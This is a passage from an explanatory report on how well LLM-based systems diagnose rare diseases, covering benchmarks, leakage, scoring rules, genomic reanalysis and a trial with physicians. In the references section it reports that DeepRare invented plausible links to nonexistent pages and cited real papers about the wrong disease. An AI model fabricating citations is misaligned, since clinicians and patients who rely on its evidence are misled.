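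Reese and colleagues' conclusion that older programs beat LLMs therefore no longer holds for the largest models in general. It still seems right for small models on the rarest diseases, which matters to hospitals that want to run an LLM on their own computers. Models newer than any in these studies have already come out and may well score higher.

### Which patients are in the test

In the most systematic attempt to reconcile the published figures, Nguyen and colleagues pooled 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. LLM-based systems ranked the right disease first 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 35.1–51.6%). Systems with retrieval, tools or fine-tuning averaged 52.5%, compared with 35.4% for LLMs alone.

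The 43.3% is a poor forecast for any particular clinic because the individual results differ so much. The researchers estimate that chance accounts for less than 1% of the variation between them. Results depended more on the collection of test cases than on the type of system. The pooled score was 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store. About 29% of the diseases in RareBench are ultra-rare, compared with 53% in the Phenopacket Store, although the researchers could find a prevalence for only about half of the Phenopacket Store's diseases.

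Rarity alone cannot explain the differences in accuracy between test collections. MAC Medline and RareBench have almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases, but LLMs working alone scored 16–20% on MAC Medline, while the best ones scored 32–46% on RareBench. MAC Medline's 302 case reports cover 301 diseases. RareBench often includes several patients with the same disease, and one part of it has 624 patients with only 74 diseases, so a system that diagnoses a few of those diseases well can get many cases right.

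Jiang and colleagues' results are better evidence that rarity matters, because all their patients came from one collection and every system received the same kind of input. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was less than half as accurate on the rarer diseases as on the more common ones. Jiang and colleagues' own matcher lost much less accuracy, so at least some of the rarer cases could be diagnosed from the findings. A plausible reason for the difference is that the matcher looks up a profile for every disease, while an LLM relies on what it learned in training, which may have included very little about the rarer ones.

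Published cases are also tidier than hospital records. *MIMIC-RD* used software to extract findings from the discharge summaries of 145 patients at the same Boston hospital where DeepRare scored 29%. Each patient had about 128 findings, compared with 16 in the cases that Reese and colleagues used. The best of five LLMs, Meta's Llama 3.3, ranked the patient's rare disease first in 19.3% of cases and in its top ten in 35.2%. A related model with extra medical training did worse, at 11.0% and 25.5%.

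These are older open models, and a current one would probably do better. But the task is closer to ordinary medicine than diagnosing from a published case report. A discharge summary includes details that a case report on a rare disease would leave out, such as an old knee injury or high blood pressure, so the system has to work out which of 128 findings belong together.

### Coded findings or full records

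Chen and colleagues compared RaDaR with DeepRare at three Chinese hospitals. RaDaR listed the right disease among its first five suggestions more often, by 21 to 35 percentage points. The table also includes RaDaR's scores with coded findings alone.

| Recall@5 | Peking Union (211 patients) | Xuanwu (35 patients) | Xijing (27 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RaDaR, full records** | 66.9% | 72.6% | 84.1% |
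| **RaDaR, coded findings only** | 35.1% | 28.6% | 55.6% |
| **DeepRare** | 32.2% | 37.1% | 63.0% |

Without the full records, RaDaR was slightly better than DeepRare at Peking Union and worse at the two smaller hospitals. Its large overall lead therefore seems to come mainly from reading the doctors' notes directly. With the full records at Peking Union, the general LLMs DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, reached 61.8% and 62.1%, so RaDaR's training on rare diseases added only about five points.

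The comparison was somewhat unfair to DeepRare because Chen and colleagues could not reproduce it in full. The results from Xuanwu and Xijing are also imprecise, since one patient at Xijing changes the score by nearly four points. RaDaR's accuracy varied between hospitals, and was 48.1% among 61 patients at a women's and children's hospital in Singapore.

Accuracy depends as much on the stage of the investigation as on the format. Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR on two versions of published cases. Its five suggestions included the right disease 42.5% of the time when the text stopped before any diagnostic test, and 70.3% of the time when the text continued until just before the final diagnosis. In *RareLens*, GPT-5's score rose similarly between visits, from 57.1% to 81.0%. Much of the accuracy in the highest published scores thus depends on tests that a doctor had already chosen, and choosing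 them is part of the expertise missing in a town like Amina's.

### What counts as a correct answer

Researchers also mark the answers differently. LLMs reply in ordinary language, so somebody has to decide whether "geleophysic dysplasia" is correct for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia type 2. Reese and colleagues accept it, because no program could identify the genetic subtype without DNA. To keep personal judgement out of the marking, they used software to match each answer to a standard catalogue of diseases. The software found a match for 94% of the LLMs' suggestions.

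Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o, rather than people, mark the answers. They had good reason to distrust human markers, because two scorers in an earlier study of GPT-4 on 80 difficult cases from a medical journal agreed on only 66% of the marks. To check GPT-4o's marking, they asked eight specialists to review 240 cases. The specialists agreed with GPT-4o in 88% of them and were more generous in 10%, perhaps because they gave credit for a closely related disease.

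On published cases, Chen and colleagues accepted a broader category if it contained fewer than ten diseases, but marked an answer wrong if it was more specific than the recorded diagnosis. On hospital records, they accepted only the exact disease or a synonym, so the same answer could be scored differently from one study to another.

Chen and colleagues report that RaDaR scored 48.17% on the Reese cases, the best of any system they tested, including Exomiser. This figure is Recall@5, so it can't be compared directly with o1-preview's 23.6%, which is Recall@1. In Reese and colleagues' own results, Exomiser had the right disease in its first three suggestions 46.3% of the time and in its first ten 58.5% of the time. Its Recall@5 must lie between those figures, quite possibly above RaDaR's. The two teams must have run Exomiser differently or marked its answers by different rules. RaDaR's result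 is therefore weak evidence that it is better than Exomiser, even when both have only coded findings.

### Cases the system may have seen before

An LLM that has read the published report of a test case may recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. This leakage is the main reason Nguyen and colleagues judged every result they pooled to be at high risk of bias. A system that searches the web during the test could also find the case report online, unless the researchers block that page.

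Older programs can benefit from leakage too. The experts who code patients for the Phenopacket Store also contribute to the disease profiles that phenotype matchers use, and one contributor account submitted 98.7% of the patient records. If a disease profile includes a finding only because one patient had it, the profile will match that patient. Jiang and colleagues tried to remove this advantage from their own matcher. It ranked the right disease first in 25.6% of the rarer cases with one correction, the figure in their main results, but in only 5.2% with a stricter one. Its true accuracy could be anywhere between the two, so its apparent lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro may not be real.

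Testing on private hospital records is the best available protection against leakage, because LLMs presumably weren't trained on them. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 58% of 975 patients from the Shanghai hospital, about the same as its average on public cases, and RaDaR also did well on private records. Memorised case reports therefore cannot explain most of these systems' success. Chen and colleagues still warn that such tests don't completely rule out leakage, and recommend testing on new patients from several hospitals.

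Hindsight is harder to remove. Even when researchers use private records, they know that each patient turned out to have a rare disease. The experts who code published cases know which disease it was, so they may record a subtle sign that a doctor would have missed at the time. Avoiding this requires a prospective study, in which the system gives its answer before anyone knows the diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues found no such study up to February 2026, and none that measured whether patients got a diagnosis sooner.

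### How the systems go wrong

In the failure analysis that Solan summarises, 41% of DeepRare's wrong diagnoses came from giving the evidence the wrong weight, and 39% came from choosing a disease that resembles the correct one. Only 3% came from fundamental errors in reasoning or in using the information it had retrieved.

In Amina's case, a system making a weighting error might treat her seizures as the most important clue and her improvement after breakfast as a minor detail. A system making a look-alike error might choose the fat-burning disorder, which also causes seizures before breakfast. Each answer would come with a sensible explanation, because most of her findings do fit. A paediatrician would find either mistake much harder to notice than an obviously foolish one.

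Guo and colleagues designed their test to expose look-alike errors. For each case, they identified diseases that resemble the right one, for example because they share many findings or a gene. They looked only at cases in which a system had put the right disease in its first ten suggestions, which most studies would count as successes. In 43.7% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's successes, at least one look-alike ranked above the right disease. The figure was 22.1% for the best of the specially trained programs for which they report it.

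When Guo and colleagues gave DeepSeek a short summary of the evidence for each disease, it ranked the right disease above 77% of its look-alikes, up from 69%. The right disease's average position in the full list did not improve.

The LLMs in *MIMIC-RD* tended to identify a disease when the patient had many of the findings that Orphanet lists for it, and to miss it when the patient had few. The patients they missed usually had at least one listed finding, so the record contained a clue, but the model ranked other diseases higher. Generalists are also most likely to want a specialist's opinion on these atypical patients.

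References are another source of error. The specialists whose review produced DeepRare's 95.4% figure accepted a reference if it was reliable and directly relevant to the system's conclusion. They accepted every reference in at least half the cases. Zhao and colleagues found two main kinds of bad reference. DeepRare sometimes generated plausible web addresses for pages that did not exist when it had no real link. It also cited real sources about the wrong disease because its diagnosis was wrong.

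A real paper about the wrong disease is more dangerous than an invented link, because it looks like confirmation, whereas anyone who clicks on the link will discover the problem. The 95.4% figure is also weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. DeepRare's first suggestion is wrong far more than 5% of the time, so the specialists must have accepted many references that supported a wrong answer.

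A correct diagnosis doesn't prove that the system considered the right evidence. Guo and colleagues compared two agentic systems that ranked diseases about equally well but differed by 56 percentage points in their coverage of the evidence on the correct disease. One of them evidently got many answers right without looking up much of the evidence a doctor would want to check.

### What a top-five score means for one decision

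DeepRare's usefulness depends heavily on what the user can do with a list of possible diseases. If it did as well on 1,000 new patients as it did in the contest with physicians, it would rank the right disease first for 644 of them, rank it second to fifth for another 141, and leave it off the list for 215.

A doctor who can test for all five diseases could diagnose up to 785 of these patients, so Recall@5 is the relevant figure for her. She would also order several unnecessary tests for many of them, and the remaining 215 patients would have five tests and still no diagnosis. Whether that is acceptable depends on the tests, since five tests on one blood sample burden a patient much less than five biopsies.

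If the doctor can act on only one answer, she would be right for 644 of the 1,000 patients by taking the first (Recall@1), but for only about 157 by picking one of the five at random. Without further evidence, she should take the first.

Nobody can reliably convert between Recall@1 and Recall@5. At the first visit, GPT-5's score in *RareLens* rises from 57.1% to 72.3% when it can make five suggestions instead of one. On the Boston hospital records, DeepRare's score rises from 29% to 39%. A paper that gives only Recall@5 therefore leaves out Recall@1, which matters most to someone with no specialist to consult.

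Some wrong first answers would also do much less harm than others, because they would still lead a laboratory to the right gene. Jiang and colleagues examined the tenth of patients for whom their phenotype matcher's confidence was highest. It was wrong about roughly three in ten of them, but 73% of those wrong answers pointed to the right gene.

A near miss could still have badly misled the patient's parents. In 7 of 15 near misses, the matcher confused a dominant disease, which needs one faulty copy of the gene, with a recessive one, which needs two. If a child has a recessive disease, each further pregnancy usually has a one-in-four risk of being affected. The risk is usually very small if the child has a dominant disease caused by a new variant that neither parent carries.

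## What can AI do when no specialist knows the answer?

Many patients remain undiagnosed even after specialists have sequenced their DNA and discussed the results at length. For some, the explanation is already in a paper or database that nobody has connected with their case, and AI has begun to find it. Others have a disease that nobody has described, or one that medicine cannot yet define. AI can still suggest ideas about these patients, but nobody can look up whether the ideas are right.

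### Reopening 376 unsolved cases

The Boston Children's Hospital project that led to 18 diagnoses mostly found explanations of the first sort. Researchers from the hospital, Harvard and OpenAI published the results in *NEJM AI* in June 2026, and OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) gives the details. They used o3 Deep Research, a general OpenAI model that searches the literature and reasons about what it finds. Several analysis programs and a team of specialists from different fields had already failed to diagnose many of the 376 cases.

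For each case, the model received the patient's HPO terms, age and gender, sometimes a clinician's notes, and a table of variants. The table gave each variant's rarity, its predicted effect on the protein, its ClinVar classification and the quality of the sequencing signal in each family member. Most cases included both parents. Alan Beggs of the hospital's Manton Center says in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a discussion with the study's authors, that a patient's data starts with about 500,000 variants. Analysts filter out the common ones, which leaves several thousand in perhaps 500 to 1,000 genes. Analysts had therefore done a good deal of sorting before the model started.

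The researchers prompted the model for the most plausible genetic explanation and the evidence for it. They refined the prompt on solved cases, adding warnings about the model's recurring mistakes, such as relying on a variant that the sequencer had read too few times. According to Beggs, the model usually proposes two to six candidates, and sometimes none of them is right. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) reports that each case took six to ten minutes.

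The researchers ran the model twice on each solved case and counted a success only if both runs were right. It succeeded in 48 of 51 cases of various rare diseases and 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. In another 15 cases, where the DNA had been read in longer stretches, it named the right gene every time and both harmful variants in 12. These scores probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the team used the solved cases to improve the prompt. The answer key was also imperfect. In an early trial on 20 cases, the model appeared to get one wrong, but the researchers rechecked the case and found that the patient had a second genetic diagnosis they had missed.

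The model also gave confidence scores, and the average minimum score was 85.6 when both runs were right and 42.1 when the answer was wrong or unknown. The scores helped reviewers decide which candidates to examine first, though a score of 85 does not mean an 85% chance of being right. Reviewers could see the scores while judging the candidates, which may have made them more inclined to accept a confident answer.

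At least two team members reviewed each candidate against the criteria clinical laboratories use to classify variants, and settled disagreements by consensus. They counted a diagnosis only if experts classed the variant as pathogenic (harmful) or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team gave the result to the family.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
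| **Neurodevelopmental conditions** | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| **Neuromuscular disease** | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| **Sudden unexpected death in childhood** | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| **Early psychosis** | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| **All** | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |

The psychosis figure comes from two patients, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The low rate for sudden death may only mean that few of those children died of a single-gene disease.

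People outside the research team had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but these were missing from the records the team reviewed. That leaves 11 new diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases. The other seven are still useful as evidence of accuracy, because neither the model nor its reviewers knew the existing diagnoses.

### What the model found

Kyra, one of the four neuromuscular patients, first had trouble with her karate stances at nine and needed a wheelchair and a ventilator by 13. The model's output led the team to a variant in the gene *HSPB8* and a form of myofibrillar myopathy, in which abnormal proteins build up in the muscles. A genetic counsellor called her with the diagnosis a week before her 28th birthday. Nobody can cure the disease or say much about its long-term course, but Kyra told ABC News that "at the very least it's nice to have a name."

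The most impressive case is one of the psychosis patients, whose variant table did not list the cause but did contain a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22. The model connected these with the child's heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems and proposed that a piece of the chromosome, 22q11.2, was missing. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion. A program that only ranks the variants in a table could not have given this answer. But the deletion causes DiGeorge syndrome, one of the better-known genetic syndromes, and a doctor who suspected it could have ordered a test.

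The model also sometimes proposed two genes when the prompt had asked for one. In one patient, a variant in *LAMA2* helped explain the muscle problems, and a variant in *FOXP1* helped explain the developmental problems. This could make the model useful as a second reader, because a specialist who has found a good explanation for half of a patient's symptoms may stop there.

All of these cases relied on existing knowledge about the genes involved. Catherine Brownstein of the Boston team says some answers were "a no-brainer" once the model pointed them out, because other researchers had linked the gene to the disease after the hospital first examined the case.

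### The missing comparison

The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the 18 diagnoses a simpler method would have found. Someone at the OpenAI event asked how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much from bringing the right data together. OpenAI's Suyash Shringarpure could not separate the two, but he said the data was definitely important.

Simpler methods find many diagnoses. Talos, an open-source program, rechecks stored DNA data against updated databases of genes and variants, using filters instead of an LLM. *Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale* (2026) reports that Talos led to 241 diagnoses among 4,735 undiagnosed people, or 5.1%. A European project, Solve-RD, diagnosed 11.6% of families with neurological or neuromuscular disease, according to *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases*.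 Boston's rate for neuromuscular disease was lower, at 6.6%, but it was based on only four diagnoses, so the difference could be chance.

These yields can't be compared fairly, because specialists had probably worked harder on many of the Boston cases. They do show that reexamining cases is valuable in itself. Microsoft's *Talos*, an account by two of the program's developers, attributes 32% of its diagnoses to newly discovered links between genes and diseases, 22% to new evidence about particular variants, and 45% to better filtering and analysis. An LLM might add most in cases like the chromosome 22 deletion, where someone must interpret a clue that the filters would discard. Running Talos and an LLM on the same patients would show how often that happens.

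The researchers also did not measure time saved, cost, changes in care or, most importantly, the work that false leads caused. If Beggs's two to six candidates per case is typical, the model produced roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates, or about 40 to 125 for each diagnosis. Two reviewers spending half an hour each on every candidate would together have spent 40 to 125 hours per diagnosis. The real figure may be much lower, since reviewers can dismiss some candidates at a glance and start with the high-confidence ones. But Brownstein, whose time the hospital is short of, says that ruling out a single variant by hand can take several hours.

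Talos's developers did measure this. In tests on patients whom experts had already analysed, Talos flagged about 1.3 variants per case and found 90% of the known diagnoses within its scope. When they reran it every month, it flagged only one new variant per 200 patients. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly cautious system at Boston Children's Hospital. It flagged variants in 42 of 2,144 patients, and clinicians considered 33 of them likely to explain the disease. A hospital with few geneticists might sensibly prefer a tool like this, even if it misses some diagnoses that an LLM would catch.

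The study left 358 of the 376 Boston cases unsolved. Some may be caused by variants it did not examine systematically, such as long repeated sequences or changes present in only some of the patient's cells. Finding those may take new laboratory work, such as sequencing RNA to see how a variant affects how cells use a gene.

### Patients at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme, takes patients whom other doctors could not diagnose. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) tested two LLMs on 90 of the network's patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Half of these patients had been seeking a diagnosis for at least 7.6 years by the time the network finished evaluating them.

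Each LLM received the summary that the network writes when a patient enters the programme. It was instructed to give a ranked list of specific genetic diseases and a separate list of non-genetic ones, with reasons and a suggested next test for each. Two physicians scored the lists without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

GPT-4o listed the exact diagnosis for 12 of the 90 patients (13.3%), and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so for nine (10.0%). The network's physicians had diagnosed five of the patients (5.6%) by clinical review. If answers with the right disease but the wrong genetic subtype also count, GPT-4o's score rises to 23.3% and Llama's to 16.7%. GPT-4o took about five seconds and cost three cents per patient.

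The study does not show that AI diagnoses can be more accurate than doctors', although Globes, in a translated Wall Street Journal article, cites these figures as a sign that they can. Shyr and colleagues only included patients with a final diagnosis, so the network eventually diagnosed all 90. The 5.6% covers clinical review alone, and the other 85 patients were presumably diagnosed through further tests. The LLMs also got credit if the right disease appeared anywhere on their lists, whereas a physician making a diagnosis has to commit to one disease.

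The LLMs also benefited from timing. The network made these diagnoses between 2016 and 2024, and both models date from 2024, so their training data could describe diseases that were unknown when a physician reviewed the case. Finally, the statistical test treated the physicians' 5.6% as an exact figure, although it represents only five patients.

The study does support the more modest conclusion that, for about one in eight of these patients, a very cheap list would have included the right disease at the start of the network's evaluation, when it could have guided the choice of tests. Newer models would probably do better. But the study doesn't show how well AI would do for patients the network never diagnosed, who are the ones for whom no specialist has the answer.

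### Variants of uncertain significance

Variants of uncertain significance, like Amina's, are common. Rockowitz and colleagues examined the first results of 6,045 patients. Such a variant was the most important finding in 1,300 of them, while 1,303 had a variant that explained their disease.

Laboratories increasingly classify a variant by adding up points for each piece of evidence. In the scale shown in teaching slides from the Mayo Foundation (2026), very strong evidence of harm earns 8 points, strong evidence 4, moderate evidence 2 and supporting evidence 1, while evidence that the variant is harmless subtracts points. A variant with a total of 0 to 5 is classed as uncertain, 6 to 9 as likely pathogenic, and 10 or more as pathogenic. The next version of the main American standard, which Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues (2026) tested in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards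 for Sequence Variant Classification*, will also include a points system.

Suppose Amina's variant earns 1 point for being absent from population databases and 2 for its predicted damage to the sugar transporter, which leaves it classified as uncertain. A better prediction from a model such as popEVE might add a point or two. If a laboratory then tests her parents, finds the variant in neither of them and counts this as strong evidence, the total rises by 4 and the variant becomes likely pathogenic. An LLM could recommend that test and do the arithmetic, but the 4 points that change the classification come from testing her parents' blood.

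Better software can increase the number of uncertain results. In *Diagnostic Yield and Genotype–Phenotype Overlap in Pediatric Autism Spectrum Disorder Patients* (2026), researchers reanalysed the exomes of 60 children using Franklin, a program for interpreting variants, and more detailed clinical information. The number of children with a positive result rose from five to nine, and the number with an uncertain result from 30 to 34.

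Acting on an uncertain genetic variant is dangerous. *Precision Medicine in Pediatric Nephrology* (2026) advises that such a variant should not guide treatment by itself, and *Beyond Conventional Autopsy* (2026) applies the same rule to sudden death. If doctors blamed an uncertain variant for a child's death, they might test the child's siblings for it, then treat those who carry it and reassure those who don't, and both decisions could be wrong. An LLM that writes a persuasive account of how the variant could have stopped the heart makes this mistake more tempting, because grieving parents want an explanation.

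A pathogenic variant is the diagnosis only if it also fits the patient's symptoms and the way the disease is inherited. Classifications can also be reversed. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* explains that larger population databases keep showing that some suspected variants are too common to cause a rare disease, and that expert groups sometimes reject a supposed link between a gene and a disease. An LLM may still repeat the original claim if more papers in its training data make the claim than withdraw it.

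### How researchers establish a new disease

One patient is not enough to establish a new disease. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a rare, harmful-looking variant in any given gene. People have about 20,000 genes, so the average person would have about 20 such variants. Finding one in a sick child is therefore weak evidence that it caused the illness. If two unrelated children have the same unusual illness, the chance that they both have such a variant in the same gene by coincidence is only about 2% (20,000 × 0.001²). For three children, it is about 0.002%.

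Hospitals look for a second and third child by sharing cases through GeneMatcher and Matchmaker Exchange, a network of such databases. *Long-read genome sequencing and variant reanalysis increase diagnostic yield in neurodevelopmental disorders* reports that this sharing has sped up the discovery of disease genes, and that new disease genes account for 42–75% of the findings when laboratories reanalyse old cases. *Evaluating genome sequencing strategies* describes candidate variants that researchers later confirmed as causes of disease through matched cases or published reports.

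The 2% figure assumes that doctors chose the children for their illness before looking at their genes. But a GeneMatcher search usually starts from a gene, and many submissions will match by chance, so the researchers must then check whether the patients have the same illness. An LLM could help by comparing long medical records. It could also mislead the researchers, because two sick children nearly always have something in common and an LLM can make that sound like convincing evidence of a shared illness.

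Experiments on cells or animals can then show whether the variant causes a similar defect and whether a working copy of the gene corrects it. These experiments can fail for technical reasons, and a variant can damage a protein without causing the patient's disease, so researchers want evidence from both patients and the laboratory.

### The proposed link between *S1PR1* and vitiligo

One of the oldest Boston cases shows how far an LLM can get in this process. The patient had misplaced heart vessels, high blood pressure in the lungs, and vitiligo, in which the immune system destroys the skin's pigment cells. The hospital had examined the case several times before the model singled out a small deletion in *S1PR1*, a gene for a receptor that helps direct the movement of immune cells.

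Brownstein did not believe it at first. But the model had found a paper from about 2000 that suggested a role for the gene in vitiligo, and had combined it with other papers to propose a mechanism. The deletion might change the receptor's shape so that the skin makes less pigment and immune cells stay in it longer. Brownstein says a person might give up after four pages of search results, while the model continued to page 30. The scientist who first isolated the gene works in the next building, and he and the Boston team are now investigating the idea.

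The researchers were right not to count this case among their 18 diagnoses. The model was prompted for an explanation, and with thousands of variants and millions of papers to draw on, it can probably construct a plausible one for many patients. Vitiligo is also fairly common, affecting perhaps 1 person in 100 or 200. In a group of 200 people with an *S1PR1* variant, one or two would be expected to have vitiligo even if the gene had nothing to do with it.

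The team cannot settle the question by reading more. They would need to find other people with damaging variants in *S1PR1* and see whether vitiligo is unusually common among them. They could also test whether the shortened receptor changes how pigment cells and immune cells behave. If both results support the idea, the model will have contributed to a discovery, but if neither does, the hospital will have spent months of laboratory time on a false lead. That risk is reasonable for a research centre, but the untested idea is a bad basis for treating the patient in the meantime.

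### Conditions without an agreed test

Laboratory work can in principle show whether *S1PR1* causes vitiligo, because doctors agree on who has vitiligo. They do not fully agree on who has ME/CFS, the current name for chronic fatigue syndrome. Without a definitive test, they rely on symptoms, and definitions differ on which are essential. A widely used 1994 definition treats a worsening of symptoms after exertion as optional, while one proposed by the US Institute of Medicine in 2015 requires it.

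An accuracy score therefore depends on which definition of the disease is used. Suppose 300 exhausted patients meet the older definition and 200 of them also meet the newer one. A program that reproduces the newer definition perfectly would find 100% of cases under that definition and 67% under the older one. Neither number shows whether the program has identified a real disease, or several diseases with similar symptoms.

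Researchers who train a program on blood samples still have to decide which samples come from patients with ME/CFS. They often compare these patients with healthy volunteers, which makes the task too easy. People with severe ME/CFS move less, sleep worse and take more medicines than healthy people, and any of these could change their blood. A doctor needs to distinguish ME/CFS from sleep apnoea, depression or an underactive thyroid, so the comparison group should include patients with those conditions.

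The World Health Organization's definition of long COVID requires that no other diagnosis explain the symptoms, so whether a patient qualifies depends partly on how thoroughly doctors have looked for one. In adults, a diagnosis of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS) requires the heart rate to rise by at least 30 beats a minute within ten minutes of standing, without a large fall in blood pressure, and symptoms to have lasted for months. But dehydration, some medicines and long bed rest can raise the heart rate in the same way. An AI system can check whether a patient meets these criteria, but a doctor still has to work out what is raising the heart rate.

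Disputes among specialists can also affect an LLM's advice about treatment. For years, many doctors advised people with ME/CFS to increase their exercise in fixed steps. NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, stopped recommending this in 2021 after reviewing weak trial evidence and patients' reports of harm. Some specialists still defend the treatment. An LLM's training data includes both views, so its advice may depend on how the patient words the question or which papers a search returns. It is sensible for developers to instruct the LLM to follow the latest guideline, but it would then repeat the guideline committee's judgement, including any mistakes.

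Researchers could instead test whether a system can predict what happens to patients, such as who will be worse a week after exercise or who will respond to a particular drug. Doctors can check such a prediction without agreeing on what ME/CFS is. Repeated success might even show researchers how to distinguish one disease from another. Such a test takes months of follow-up on new patients, which is much slower than scoring a model on old records, but it measures something patients care about.

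### What a provisional label is worth

The best argument for letting AI suggest these labels is that doctors often miss the conditions. A specialist in POTS and related disorders told the Wall Street Journal that some of her patients had been ill for 50 years before she became the first to diagnose them. Globes reports that patients now arrive within months of their first symptoms because a chatbot has suggested POTS. Fidji Simo, a former OpenAI executive who has the condition, waited about nine months for her diagnosis and thinks today's tools would have shortened the wait considerably. She says her doctors were too focused on her difficult pregnancy.

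A suggestion of POTS is also easy to follow up, since measuring the pulse lying down and standing up takes minutes. But Globes does not report how many patients came to the specialist's clinic with a chatbot's suggestion and turned out not to have POTS. Some people may also have accepted the label without seeing a doctor, and the clinic's cases would not include them.

A diagnosis can help even when no treatment exists. "The right diagnosis is unbelievably powerful, even if you can't do something," Hamosh says in Live Science's *'The right diagnosis is unbelievably powerful'* (2026). Stav Rones, a software engineer who took part in the Manton Center's research, said at the OpenAI event that his diagnosis connected him with other patients, helped him plan a family and let him avoid activities that might harm him. His first diagnosis had been wrong, however, and a wrong diagnosis can lead patients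 to the wrong community and to unsuitable precautions and advice about having children.

A premature label does the most damage when it ends the investigation. If a doctor writes "long COVID" in the record of a woman whose exhaustion comes from failing adrenal glands, later doctors may attribute each new symptom to long COVID and miss a treatable disease that can kill her. The mistake can also lead to misdiagnosis in other patients. If her record is used to train a future model, the model will learn to associate symptoms like hers with long COVID, and tests on records with the same mistake will mark that answer as correct.

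Withholding a label until medicine understands the condition would be worse for many people, who would go without sick pay, school support or advice on managing their symptoms. A doctor can reduce the risk by recording exactly what is known, for example that the patient meets the criteria for POTS, that the cause is unknown and that thyroid and adrenal tests were normal in March. An LLM could draft this entry and list findings that should prompt further investigation, such as weight loss or fainting while lying down. Danielle Carnival, head of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network Foundation, warns that AI may only add to patients' confusion if it gives them more information without a clear next step. She thinks families already have to become experts in their own diseases far too quickly.

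## Can a generalist or a patient use AI in place of the specialist?

Generalists correctly identify many more rare diseases with an AI system than with a search engine. However, they also become more confident in their wrong answers and often fail to notice when the system has misled them. Patients who use a chatbot on their own benefit much less than its test scores would suggest, although a few families have used one to find a diagnosis that many doctors had missed.

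### Physicians with and without RaDaR

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals for a randomised trial of RaDaR, their small fine-tuned LLM. The physicians worked in paediatrics, internal medicine or neurology and had a median of four years' experience. Each received five written cases from their own field. All the patients had a confirmed rare disease, and the researchers ended each record before the diagnosis or any definitive test, such as sequencing.

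The physicians first answered from memory, then tried the same cases again with help. One group could search the internet but not use an LLM, while the other had the internet and RaDaR. Seventy-six physicians finished. From memory, the two groups were right in 11.5% and 13.3% of cases. The internet raised the first group's accuracy to 28.0%, and the internet and RaDaR together raised the second group's to 49.4%, a difference of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 32). Both groups took just under four minutes per case.

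This is a large gain for so little time, but an ordinary clinic might gain less. Many doctors already use general LLMs, which came within about five points of RaDaR on full records from the hospital that supplied these cases, so ChatGPT might have given the first group much of the same benefit. The scorers also accepted a closely related disease as correct. And the physicians had good reason to expect rare diseases because the enrolment survey had asked what they thought of using LLMs to diagnose them, a hint that Amina's paediatrician would not have.

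### More right answers and more confident mistakes

The physicians rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each case. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 to 65.9% of wrong answers in the RaDaR group and 27.1% in the internet group. But the RaDaR group gave fewer wrong answers, so it helps to compare the groups across all cases.

| Share of all cases | Internet alone (200 cases) | Internet and RaDaR (180 cases) |
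|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| **Wrong, with high confidence** | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| **Wrong, with lower confidence** | 52.5% | 17.2% |

With RaDaR, correct answers rose by 21 percentage points and confident mistakes by 14. Both increases were offset by a drop in the bottom row, the cases in which physicians were wrong but suspected they might be.

The two can rise together because RaDaR offers named diseases, with reasons, for every patient. A physician who searches the internet for a strange set of symptoms often finds nothing that fits, and knows it. RaDaR's correct suggestions make her right more often, because it covers far more diseases than she has read about. But when all its suggestions are wrong, she still gets a specific diagnosis and an explanation based on her patient's findings. If she judges an answer by how coherent the explanation is, her confidence will rise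 whether the suggestions are right or wrong.

A physician's confidence may be no less reliable with RaDaR than without it. Chen and colleagues report that physicians in both groups were similarly confident about their right answers. If they were highly confident about every right answer, about 60% of highly confident answers were correct with RaDaR and 59% without it. But physicians using RaDaR were less likely to doubt their wrong answers. They were less than highly confident about 31 of 91 wrong answers, compared with 105 of 144 in the internet group. This was an exploratory analysis, and each physician contributed five cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

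Doubt matters because it makes a doctor refer the patient, order another test or keep the case open. A confident mistake in a referral letter may cause a delay of only a few weeks if a specialist will read the letter anyway, but in Amina's town nobody will. If her paediatrician did as well as the physicians who used RaDaR, she would be right about 49 of every 100 such children and confidently wrong about 33. Getting 49 right is a great improvement on the 12 or so she could have diagnosed from memory. Whether the 33 come to harm depends on what she does next, and she is more likely to skip the lumbar puncture if she already feels sure.

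### When the suggestion is wrong

Two smaller studies looked more closely at how doctors respond to an LLM's suggestions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 doctors at a large Chinese hospital to diagnose five cases each of rare blood diseases. Half were haematologists, and the others had recently finished their residency or specialised in something else. For each case, the doctors gave one diagnosis from the admission record, a second after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, and a third after reading the model's reasoning.

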